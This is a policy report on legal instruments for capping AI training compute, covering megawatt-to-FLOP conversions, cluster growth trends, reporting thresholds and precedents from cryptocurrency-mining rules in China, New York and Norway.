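# Legal instruments for limiting AI training compute

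## Background: AI training, its electricity use and the kinds of legal limit

A legal limit on AI training compute is a rule that restricts how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. The rule can set the amount directly, or it can work indirectly by restricting the chips, buildings or electricity that training needs. States already have some experience with indirect limits on other kinds of computing. China has listed cryptocurrency mining as an industry to be eliminated, several governments license miners, and others ration electricity or permits for data centres.

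Compute is attractive as a point of control mostly because it depends on physical hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to withhold, whereas somebody has to make, ship, house and power AI chips. A few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of them, in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. The paper also warns that controls on compute can threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and that they miss specialised models that are dangerous but need little computing.

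### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets the values of those parameters. A computer passes a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this with the next batch. A training run is the whole process from start to finish. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, illustrates its newest product with a projected run in which a model with 10 trillion parameters learns from 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in a month.

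Every adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. The similar term FLOP/s means the rate at which a machine performs them. For example, an NVIDIA A100 chip running at its peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

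The largest training runs are too big for one chip. NVIDIA's H100, which became the standard unit for measuring AI computing power, sustains perhaps 4 x 10^14 FLOP/s in real training, so a single H100 would need about 7,900 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. To finish in months, developers divide the work among tens of thousands of chips.

Chips training the same model have to exchange intermediate results and pool their adjustments before the next step can begin, so one slow connection can leave the rest waiting. A frontier run therefore needs a cluster, meaning many chips with fast links between them. The same number of chips scattered over ordinary internet connections would be a poor substitute. According to NVIDIA, the link between H100s within a server carries 900 gigabytes a second. Sastry and colleagues say developers usually concentrate a cluster in a large data centre because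 communication is less efficient over longer distances.

### How training differs from inference and from mining

Once training has fixed a model's parameters, the developer can run the model to produce answers, which is called inference. Inference uses much the same chips as training, but each user's question is largely independent of the others, so an operator can spread the work over many sites and vary it with demand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates the energy for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses up to about 97 gigawatt-hours by the conversion given below, as much as some 160 billion such replies.

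The overall split of AI computing between training and inference is uncertain. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each accounted for roughly a third of power demand. Brookings, the American think tank, reports estimates that inference accounts for as much as 80 to 90% of computing. These figures may not be directly comparable, because one measures power and the other computing, and experiments could be counted as either training or inference. Even so, they differ too much for a drafter to assume that training makes up any fixed share of a data centre's load.

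A proof-of-work mining machine repeats one simple calculation with varying inputs until it finds a result that the network accepts. Unlike the steps of AI training, each attempt is independent of all the others, so the machines need almost no communication with each other and can run in a shed or a shipping container wherever power is cheap. A miner who switches off for an hour loses only that hour's income. Developers can pause a training cluster too, since they save copies of the parameters as they go, but very expensive hardware then sits unused. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware of Colossus, the leading AI cluster in March 2025, cost $7 billion and needed about 300 MW. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing that much power for a year would cost about $210 million, or 3% of the hardware price. Electricity is a much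 larger part of a miner's costs, so there is no reason to expect that a surcharge that ruins a miner would also ruin an AI developer.

The hardware is also different. Bitcoin-mining machines can do nothing else, so an inspector who finds a hall full of them knows what they are for. But the inspector couldn't tell from the hardware alone whether a hall full of H100s was being used to train a model, answer questions or simulate the climate.

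### The kinds of legal limit

The instruments in the sections that follow take hold at different points: the activity, the electricity, the building, the firm and the run itself.

Catalogue listing regulates an activity by classifying it. China's industrial catalogue classifies lines of business as encouraged, restricted or eliminated, and the category affects whether a firm can get investment approval and credit and what price it pays for electricity. Other rules already refer to the catalogue, so to shrink an activity the state can add an entry instead of passing a new statute, as it did with cryptocurrency mining.

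Energy rules regulate electricity use. They include efficiency standards, consumption quotas, and differential pricing, which is a surcharge on activities or firms that the state wants to discourage. Efficiency standards often set a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Most energy rules apply to computing regardless of its purpose.

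In a permit pause, often called a moratorium, an authority stops issuing permits or grid connections for a class of facility for a set time. The pause usually covers only facilities above a certain size, which in New York is 50 MW. Facilities that already have their permits and connections are not normally affected.

Under operator licensing, a firm may not run the activity without a licence. The authority can attach conditions to the licence, inspect the firm, and withdraw the licence. Several governments license miners this way, and a licence for operators of large AI clusters would be similar.

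A cap on training runs limits training compute directly by forbidding any run above a stated number of FLOP, regardless of who performs it or where the power comes from. Such caps have been proposed.

A reporting threshold differs from a cap, although both are set in FLOP. A developer may train a model above a reporting threshold as long as it meets certain duties. Heim and Koessler describe the two best-known examples as they stood in 2024. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and required companies to notify the government, report their security measures and share the results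 of safety tests. A separate rule in the order required companies to report merely possessing a computing cluster above a certain capacity per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither the Act nor the order prohibited a training run because of its size.

Heim and Koessler think training compute thresholds should serve as a first filter, with restrictions based on closer examination of the model. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before a run begins, and it correlates with a model's capabilities, but it is a crude proxy for risk. Their argument counts against a cap based on FLOP alone, though they allow for precautionary measures at a compute threshold if regulators can later remove them.

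### Converting megawatts into training compute

Several of these instruments count megawatts, while the AI thresholds count FLOP. To compare them one needs a conversion, and every later section uses this one:

training compute = (site power / power per chip) x peak FLOP/s per chip x utilisation x seconds

The first term is the number of chips the site can power. Multiplying it by the peak rate gives the site's theoretical speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a real run achieves, because chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another. The last term is the length of the run.

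NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training in recent years, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the calculation. Without sparsity the peak is half that, or about 10^15 FLOP/s, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its cluster confirms. The chip draws up to 700 W. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of its cluster database, multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the server's ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. To account for cooling and losses in power conversion, we use the average PUE of 1.10 that Pilz and colleagues estimate for AI data centres in 2025. The total is 700 W x 1.82 x 1.10, or 1.4 kW per chip. The 40% utilisation matches the value Pilz and colleagues use. The 90-day period, or 7.8 million seconds, is a convention.

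One H100 then performs 10^15 x 0.4 x 7.8 million, or about 3.1 x 10^21 FLOP, during the run. A megawatt powers 714 of these chips, which together perform about 2.2 x 10^24 FLOP.

The 2026 chip used here is NVIDIA's Rubin, which is now in full production. NVIDIA rates it at 4 x 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and says that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kW per chip. The table shows the site power needed for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. It also covers 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format that developers have partly adopted and that both chips process faster.

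| Training compute | H100 chips (16-bit) | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.23 MW | 0.20 MW | 0.05 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 2.3 MW | 2.0 MW | 0.46 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 23 MW | 20 MW | 4.6 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | 230 MW | 200 MW | 46 MW |

In 16-bit arithmetic, then, the same megawatts yield 2.2 times as much training compute with Rubin as with the H100. In 8-bit arithmetic the gain is about fivefold. A developer who changes both the chip and the format gets nearly ten times as much, though a run that does only part of its work in 8-bit lands somewhere between the columns. (NVIDIA also lists a 4-bit training format at twice the 8-bit speed.)

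The Rubin columns are probably optimistic. NVIDIA's 2.5 kW figure is based on its own site design, and the company does not state whether the 100 MW includes cooling. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud vendor CUDO Compute, lists 2.3 kW for the chip alone, which would leave almost nothing for the rest of the server unless operators run the chips below their maximum power. With the H100's overheads added to 2.3 kW, each Rubin needs 4.6 kW, a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP needs 37 MW, and the gain over the H100 falls from 2.2 times to 1.2 times. The true gain for 16-bit work is likely between those two values.

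The H100 figures also depend on the assumptions behind them. Pilz and colleagues originally used an overhead factor of 2.03, which gives 1.56 kW per chip and 50 MW for 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates a total overhead of 2.44 for a newer NVIDIA system at peak load, mainly because it uses a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of a yearly average. Applied to an H100, that would mean 1.7 kW per chip and 55 MW. Utilisation and duration matter more than the overhead factor. At 30% utilisation, the 45 MW estimate rises to 60 MW. A developer willing to train for 180 days needs only half the power, about 22 MW, and so could stay under a threshold set in megawatts.

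The effect of a power limit also depends on which measure of power it uses. The conversion uses the total power that the site can draw. Published rankings often give IT power, which excludes cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that total facility power is 20 to 50% higher. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, so a site that can draw 45 MW might average only 27 to 36 MW. A statute with a 45 MW threshold would cover that site only if the threshold applied to capacity rather than average consumption.

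Existing sites provide a rough check on the H100 calculation, which gives 1.27 kW per chip before cooling. Their capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, a unit in which one H100's peak performance counts as 1. Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents, or 0.81 kW for each. Abilene therefore gets about 1.6 times as much performance per watt as the H100 columns imply, as expected for a site with newer chips. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.27 kW per H100-equivalent. Power is only a loose guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle has the most IT power of any known AI data centre, 10% more than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, but 26% less computing capacity than Colossus 2.

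### How fast clusters and their power use are growing

Pilz and colleagues have made the most systematic measurement of the long-term trend. They collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted growth rates to those that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
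| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5x | 2.4–2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5–1.8x |
| Power requirement | 2.0x | 1.6–2.2x |
| Performance per watt | 1.34x | 1.25–1.43x |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x | 1.8–2.1x |

In January 2019, Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 chips, had the highest power requirement of the leading systems, at 13 MW. In March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips. Almost all of the gain in efficiency came from better chips, since cooling and power conversion had little waste left to remove. The data set covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

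Growth since then has been faster. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. It was 760,000 by May 2026, and by November Colossus 2 had reached 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months and that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. That improvement is consistent with the two doubling times, because capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, a ratio of 1.4.

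Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle at 1,037 MW today and projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028. These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The largest sites so far are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

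A training run may use only a fraction of a site's power, because operators divide their sites among many jobs and customers. In *Frontier training power draw*, the commentator Dror Poleg uses Epoch's data to estimate that the largest single run up to August 2026 drew somewhat over 100 MW, about a tenth of the power of the largest site. Pilz and colleagues had earlier found that, from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required. The biggest sites could therefore already support much larger runs than anyone is known to have carried out. A 90-day run using all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation would use about 3.5 x 10^27 FLOP.

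A training run could also need more power than one site can supply. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. A threshold that applies to each site separately would not capture the full size of such a run.

The efficiency trend may matter most to drafters because it changes how much computation a fixed number of megawatts allows. With H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, a 50 MW site can perform about 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. With Rubin chips, at NVIDIA's own power figure, it can perform 2.5 x 10^26. If efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, the compute available under an unchanged megawatt threshold grows 4.3-fold in five years; at 1.4-fold a year, it grows 5.4-fold. By contrast, a FLOP threshold covers more and smaller developers each year unless somebody raises it, because reaching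 it takes less power and money as chips improve.

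## Defining what is limited: the unit of measurement and the purpose of the computing

Anyone drafting a limit has to decide what it counts and which computing it applies to, and each choice affects the other. Electrical power, in megawatts, is easy to measure, but a hospital's servers use it too, so a power limit meant only for AI training needs a separate test of purpose. A limit on the FLOP in a training run already applies only to training, but officials cannot read FLOP off a meter as they can with power.

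### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Who can measure it | When the figure is available | How it goes out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megawatts | Grid company, from the connection agreement and the meter | Before building | The same power yields more compute each year |
| Floor area | Planning authority, from the drawings | Before building | Operators fit more power into each square metre |
| Number of chips | Seller, operator or inspector | At purchase or installation | Each new chip is faster |
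| FLOP/s | Anyone with the chip count and the maker's data sheet | At installation | Smaller firms reach it as chips get cheaper |
| Total FLOP | Developer, with checks by its cloud provider | As an estimate before the run, exactly only afterwards | Smaller firms reach it, and better algorithms need fewer FLOP for the same result |

Power is the unit governments know best. Norway requires every data centre above 500 kW to register, according to the *Foreword* to the government's 2025 data-centre strategy. A later chapter, *A data centre industry for a greener future*, adds that anyone planning a centre above 2 MW must first analyse whether others could use its waste heat. These thresholds are low by AI standards. A 500 kW site full of H100s could perform about 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a ninth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Applicants for a grid connection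 have to state how much power they need, so the figure exists before anyone builds. But if a site has its own power plant, the grid company may have no record of how much power the computers draw.

Floor area is the worst of the five, because a limit loose enough for ordinary data centres would leave room for a large AI cluster. The Norwegian strategy describes a 10,000 square metre data centre near Oslo whose solar panels should produce 450 MWh a year, about 3.5% of the building's consumption. The building therefore draws about 1.5 MW on average. At NVIDIA's figure of 2.5 kW per Rubin chip, eight racks of 72 chips would draw about as much.

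A limit on the number of chips is simple to inspect, but the amount of computing it allows depends on the chip. In a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.1 x 10^25 FLOP, while 10,000 Rubins perform about 1.2 x 10^26. A maker can also put two processors in one package and sell them as one chip, so the statute would have to define "chip".

Counting FLOP/s avoids both problems because it measures the chips' total speed, regardless of how many there are. Executive Order 14110 used this unit in its reporting rule for clusters. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI. It did not specify a number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s reach 10^20, but in 8-bit arithmetic 50,000 are enough, and counting sparsity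 would halve the number again. A drafter who uses FLOP/s should state the format and exclude sparsity.

Total FLOP is the only unit that describes the training run itself, but it is also the least settled. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring it and that most published estimates count only the last big run, without earlier tests or later refinements. Anyone drafting a cap therefore has to decide what to add up. Heim and Koessler prefer the term "operations" because training could move to integer arithmetic, which a statute that mentions only floating-point operations would miss. They argue that a cloud provider could verify a customer's total without disclosing the customer's secrets. A developer that owns its cluster has no outside provider to verify its total.

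Better algorithms make a limit set in any of the table's units less effective, because developers can train an equally capable model with less compute. The law journal article cites research estimating that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using about 6 x 10^24 FLOP.

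### Power limits and long runs

A limit on megawatts or FLOP/s caps how fast a developer can compute, but not for how long. A site that draws 10 MW and runs H100s in 16-bit arithmetic performs 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 9 x 10^25 in a year, and it passes 10^26 after about 13 months.

Developers have a commercial reason not to stretch a run indefinitely, because methods improve while it is under way. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and starts the run L months before it. The compute is proportional to L, but the methods are L months old by the end. If the efficiency of methods doubles every nine months, the value of the run is proportional to L x 2^(-L/9), which is greatest when L is 9/ln 2, or about 13 months. Under these assumptions, a developer facing a power limit would extend a three-month run to at most about 13 months, which would give it 4.3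 times the FLOP. The developer would go on longer if it could adopt new methods during the run, or if progress slowed down.

A power limit restrains total compute only loosely. A drafter who cares about the total can add a limit in FLOP or in megawatt-hours, which utilities already meter. But megawatt-hours have the same defect as megawatts, because they also count electricity the site uses for other purposes.

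### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

The Norwegian strategy cites an estimate from a 2024 report by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, that about 10% of AI's energy goes to developing models, 30% to training them and 60% to inference. This split is closer to Epoch AI's rough thirds than to the estimates reported by Brookings, in which inference takes up to 90%.

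A 100 MW site with H100s would perform 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP of training in 90 days if training made up 10% of its computing, and 7 x 10^25 FLOP if it made up a third. These shares are averages over many companies, and a particular site may switch from only training one month to only inference the next using the same chips.

Reinforcement learning has made the boundary between training a model and using it less clear. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model produces each attempt with the same calculation it uses to answer a user's question. The attempts don't depend on one another, so a developer can produce them on separate machines, even in another building.

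A law that restricted training but exempted inference would let the developer count much of this work as inference. But counting all inference whose output ends up in training data as training would be too broad, because it would include ordinary chatbot conversations whenever the developer later used the transcripts for training.

Heim and Koessler recommended leaving such later stages out of the count because, in 2024, these stages usually added about 1% to the compute of the main run. Excluding one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14%. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, so that advice now looks risky for drafters.

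### Testing the hardware

There are at least five ways for a statute to identify training, and each makes its own errors.

| Test | What it wrongly includes | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of hardware | Inference and scientific work on AI chips | Training on chips outside the definition |
| Algorithm | Small, harmless training runs | Methods outside the definition |
| Declared use | Sites that have stopped training but not updated their entry | False declarations |
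| Operator | Everything else a listed firm does | Developers who rent from an unlisted firm |
| Individual run | Large runs for harmless purposes, such as weather models | Runs that the developer splits up or conceals |

The hardware test works well for Bitcoin's single-purpose machines, but less well for cryptocurrencies mined on graphics processors, as Ethereum was until 2022. NVIDIA sold miners versions of these processors with much of their ability to do other work disabled. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) tried to use one of them, the CMP 170HX, for AI. The CMP 170HX shares its basic design with the A100, a chip made for AI, but has only 8 GB of memory, compared with the A100's 40 or 80 GB.

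With ordinary software, the card reached 0.39 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, about 1/32 of what its design allows. The restriction affects an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. When Xing compiled the software to avoid that instruction, the speed rose to about 6.2 trillion FLOP/s, half of what the design allows. Xing then ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The card generated text at 39 to 78% of the speed predicted from a comparison with the A100, helped by its fast memory, which NVIDIA had left intact because mining needs it. When reading prompts, it reached only 14 to 45% of the predicted speed.

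Xing, an independent researcher, tested only one card and did not attempt training. A large training run on such cards looks impractical because they hold only small models and each connects to its host computer over an old, narrow link that carries about 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 between H100s. But a statute that classified hardware by product name would have treated this card as incapable of AI work, even though a software change recovered some of that ability. It is safer to define AI hardware by physical features that large training runs need, such as fast links between chips, although clusters for inference and science often have these features too.

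Buildings are easier to convert to a new use than machines are. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* reports that some Norwegian cryptocurrency miners are switching to AI, and that power use in one region fell from late 2025 because a large site had stopped mining before converting. Regulators would miss such a change if the permit required them to check a site's purpose only before construction.

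### Naming the algorithm

A New York law enacted in 2022 defines the computing it covers by the algorithm used, regardless of the type of machine or company. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021), covers the use of certain consensus algorithms, the procedures by which participants in a blockchain agree on the next entry. The definition applies only if competitors race to complete each block and the difficulty changes in a way that makes each competitor use more energy. It excludes proof of stake, an alternative that needs only 0.2% of the energy, according to the Sierra Club's *DEC Approves Seneca Lake Bitcoin Mining Permit, Hochul's Environmental Backsliding Detailed* (2025).

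Miners can't easily evade such a definition, because a proof-of-work network rejects any result that doesn't come from the prescribed calculation. But AI developers can change their training methods whenever they like, and people outside the company would not notice. A definition that named today's methods might soon be obsolete, while a general one ("adjusting the parameters of a model") would cover a student's homework unless the law also set a minimum size.

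New York attached a narrow restriction to this definition. The New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*, the enacted section, barred the state for two years from issuing air permits to power plants that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied miners directly rather than through the public grid. The rule covered a plant even if only part of its output went to a miner. Existing plants could renew their permits as long as the miners' electricity use did not rise. Miners who bought their power from the grid could expand freely.

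The law also required a study of the industry's environmental effects within a year, and the legislature meant the findings to arrive while the two-year halt was still in force. The state missed that deadline. By April 2024 the environmental department had only settled the study's scope (NYS DEC, 2024), and it published a draft in May 2025, after the halt had ended. *Cryptic No More* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) describes the draft as going beyond emissions to examine costs, benefits and steps the state could take. In October, Reinvent Albany (2025) relayed an appeal by Earthjustice and 27 other environmental organisations to finish the study.

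Restricting an activity may depend little on defining it in law. In mid-2022, before New York's cryptocurrency mining law took effect, the state refused an air permit to its best-known mining plant, Greenidge on Seneca Lake. Earthjustice's *New York State Denies Air Pollution Permit* reports that the state refused because mining there conflicted with its climate goals. The grounds came from the general climate law, and officials did not need a definition of mining to use it. The state approved a permit in November 2025, after the mining law's halt had ended.

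The Digital Chamber, an industry association, objected that New York had not sidelined any other industry for its energy use, and that deciding who may use power sets a dangerous precedent. A law that singled out AI training would face the same objection. New York's definition is vulnerable to it because the legislature's stated concern was emissions, and the emissions from a kilowatt-hour don't depend on what the computer is doing. A law on AI training could more easily justify singling out one use if its purpose were to limit risks from the models themselves.

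In the European Parliament, opponents of proof of work tried to restrict the product of mining. Their amendment to a wider law on crypto-assets targeted assets that rely on proof of work, wherever they are mined. Conservatives and free-market liberals on the economic affairs committee defeated it on 14 March 2022 by 30 votes to 23, with six abstentions (Fortune, 2022). The committee adopted the wider draft the same day by 31 votes to 4, with 23 abstentions (Preiss, 2022). The compromise was a duty to disclose environmental impact, which Greenberg Traurig's *MICA Regulation* describes as the "softer" option.

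The AI counterpart would be a rule on selling models, triggered by the amount of compute used to train them. It could apply to models trained abroad, which a limit on local clusters cannot do. It would not stop a developer from training a model and keeping it for internal use.

### Relying on what operators declare

Norway has spent four years trying to make a rule against cryptocurrency mining. In 2022 the governing parties rejected a ban, partly because they objected in principle to discriminating between data centres based on "politically defined" usefulness, according to *Kritikk mot regjeringa for misvisande informasjon om kryptoforbod*, a report by the public broadcaster NRK. In 2024 ministers promised to stop mining, but the bill they presented only created a register. Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, explained that the state could not ban individual industries.

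A year later her government planned something similar. *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining* (Rasmussen, 2025) reported that a temporary ban on new mining centres could begin that autumn. Under the strategy, a national planning provision adopted by royal decree would forbid new data centres that "mainly engage in energy-intensive cryptocurrency mining". The government did not want the ban to affect AI or useful applications of blockchains.

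An absolute amount of mining or training is a better trigger for a rule than whether a data centre "mainly" does either. Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a report by the Norwegian parliament's energy committee, states that of 88 data centres registered in early January 2026, eight used between 30 and 100% of their electricity for mining. If "mainly" means more than half, a rule would cover a 1 MW centre that uses 60% of its power for mining but not a 100 MW centre that uses 40%. A rule on sites that "mainly" train AI would have the same flaw on a larger scale, since less than half the capacity of the biggest sites is enough for a frontier run.

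According to Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026), Norway's parliament asked the government in March 2026 to propose a ban on new cryptocurrency mining centres. The request did not define the term. According to *Norway and Data centres*, a commentary by the law firm BAHR, it is an open question where to draw the line between mining as a main activity and as a secondary one. Two parties on the committee wanted the law to keep mining clearly separate from AI and other data centres, as British Columbia does when it allots electricity.

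*Krypto-forbud står i stampe* (Kristiansen, 2026) reported that by August there was still no ban and the number of mining centres was growing. In November, TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway* reported that Norway had already imposed a temporary ban. That is doubtful, because Rystad Energy describes the exclusion of new mining sites as part of a future licensing scheme.

The register has been more successful than the ban. Digi.no's *Strøm nok til hele Stavanger går med til å lage kryptovaluta* reports a later count in which nine of 106 data centres declared that they mined cryptocurrency or would do so. They had set aside 183 MW for it, about 20% of the power subscribed by all operating data centres. A member of parliament said she had asked for this number before and that it had been hard to establish. The operators reported the figure themselves, but it is close to Rystad Energy's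 estimate of about 200 MW at six mining centres.

Operators made those declarations before any ban existed, and they would have more reason to distort their answers if a ban depended on them. Electricity meters offer some check on miners, because miners tend to run identical machines around the clock. Many AI operators could not answer reliably even if they wanted to, because they rent out their chips and may not know what customers run on them.

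### Judging the operator or the run

Under Norway's newest plan, announced on 9 November 2026, the government aims to introduce licences for data centres (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). The scheme will favour centres that serve defence, police, health care and critical infrastructure such as the mobile network (Reuters, *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom*, 2026). The government wants to meet the national need for AI but restrict global cloud companies' and cryptocurrency firms' access to land and electricity. It has thus accepted a kind of sorting by usefulness that the previous government called wrong in principle.

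An operator test is easy to apply when one organisation owns the building, the chips and the work, but in cloud computing these often belong to three different organisations. A global cloud company might train a model for Norwegian hospitals, and a firm licensed to serve hospitals might rent its spare chips to an AI developer. Three of the parties on the Norwegian committee complained that municipalities often don't know who a data centre's customers are, and wanted every licence to require that owners and customers be known. Without that information, an operator test is a poor guide to what the computing is for.

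Testing each run is the most accurate approach because it is based on the actual training and its size. The evidence is the developer's plans and the logs of the software that assigns work to chips. An authority can't use this test when it decides on a building permit, because nobody yet knows which runs the building will host.

### A sample definition

The following text combines the units and tests that work best. It selects clusters by their computing speed before they start work, then applies a test based on what they do.

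> A covered training cluster is a set of processors that
>
> (a) can work together on one training run, at one or more sites;
>
> (b) have a combined peak speed of at least 3 x 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, without sparsity; and
>
> (c) perform training.
>
> The authority shall presume that processors meeting (a) and (b) perform training, unless the operator's records show that the processors used for training never together reached the speed in (b).
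>
> Training means computation that adjusts an AI model's parameters or is done to produce material for that adjustment.

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation requires roughly the speed in (b). That is the speed of 30,000 H100s drawing about 42 MW, or of 7,500 Rubins drawing 19 MW at NVIDIA's figure. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the text specifies a number format and includes clusters spread over several sites. A cluster of chips designed for 8-bit work might be slow enough in 16-bit arithmetic to fall below the threshold, so the authority would need the power to add figures for other formats. The presumption puts the burden of proof on operators because they have the records, but this includes operators who never train anything.

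The statute plainly covers a 100 MW training site with H100s, which has a peak speed of 7.1 x 10^19 FLOP/s. It does not cover a 40 MW site with the same chips, which reaches 2.9 x 10^19 FLOP/s, although that site could perform 3.6 x 10^26 FLOP in a year. The statute would need an additional limit in total FLOP to cover a year-long run at the smaller site.

A 100 MW site that only answers users' questions has the same chips and speed as a training site of that size, so the authority presumes that it trains unless the operator shows otherwise. If a developer uses the site to produce attempts for reinforcement learning, that work counts as training, even if the parameters are adjusted elsewhere. Users' ordinary conversations do not count, because their purpose is to serve the user. Developers could exploit this by offering a cheap service mainly to collect training material, and the authority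 would then have to argue about the developer's motives.

A university supercomputer with 1,000 H100s has a thirtieth of the threshold speed, so its users may train whatever they like. A national laboratory with 40,000 H100s would exceed the threshold and would need records showing that it simulates the climate and does not train large models. Exempting all research institutions would be simpler, but a developer could then avoid the limit by renting time from one.

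A farm of Bitcoin machines falls outside the definition whatever its size. A farm of the cards that Xing tested would need about 590,000 of them to reach the threshold on paper. Xing estimates that NVIDIA sold 12,000 to 37,000 of these cards in a year, which is probably an underestimate. Even with enough cards, their slow links would rule out a large joint training run. If a mining farm's owner replaces its machines with AI chips, the farm becomes a covered cluster once it meets the test, even if the building's permit still describes it as a mine.

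## Listing an activity for elimination: China's industrial catalogue and cryptocurrency mining

China's industrial catalogue is called the Guiding Catalogue for Industrial Restructuring. The 2024 edition is 140 pages long and deals mostly with furnaces, boilers, chemical plants and textile machinery, but the catalogue has also listed cryptocurrency mining for elimination since December 2021.

### How the catalogue works

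The catalogue is based on interim provisions that China's cabinet, the State Council (2005), issued on 2 December 2005. The first edition, the National Development and Reform Commission's *Directory Catalogue on Readjustment of Industrial Structure (Version 2005)* (2005), came into force the same day. The commission is the country's economic planning agency. Under the provisions, the State Council approves the catalogue, and the commission can then adjust parts of it together with the ministries concerned. The commission has used this power for quite small changes. Its decision on the 2011 edition, *国家发展改革委关于修改《产业结构调整指导目录（2011年本）》有关条款的决定*, reworded some entries and added others, including one for building offshore wind farms.

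The current edition, the National Development and Reform Commission's *产业结构调整指导目录（2024年本）*, has three lists. Any lawful activity that appears on none of them is "permitted".

| Category | What belongs in it | New projects | Existing plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraged | Technology, equipment and products that do much for development | Usual approval; the state encourages banks to lend | Usual rules |
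| Restricted | Outdated processes, and capacity that fails entry conditions or works against safety or carbon goals | No investment, approval, loans or permits | May upgrade within a set period; banks may go on lending |
| Eliminated | Outdated processes, equipment and products that break the law, waste resources, pollute, are unsafe or obstruct carbon goals | No investment or credit | Must close by the deadline; banks recover their loans |
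| Permitted | Everything else that is lawful | Usual rules | Usual rules |

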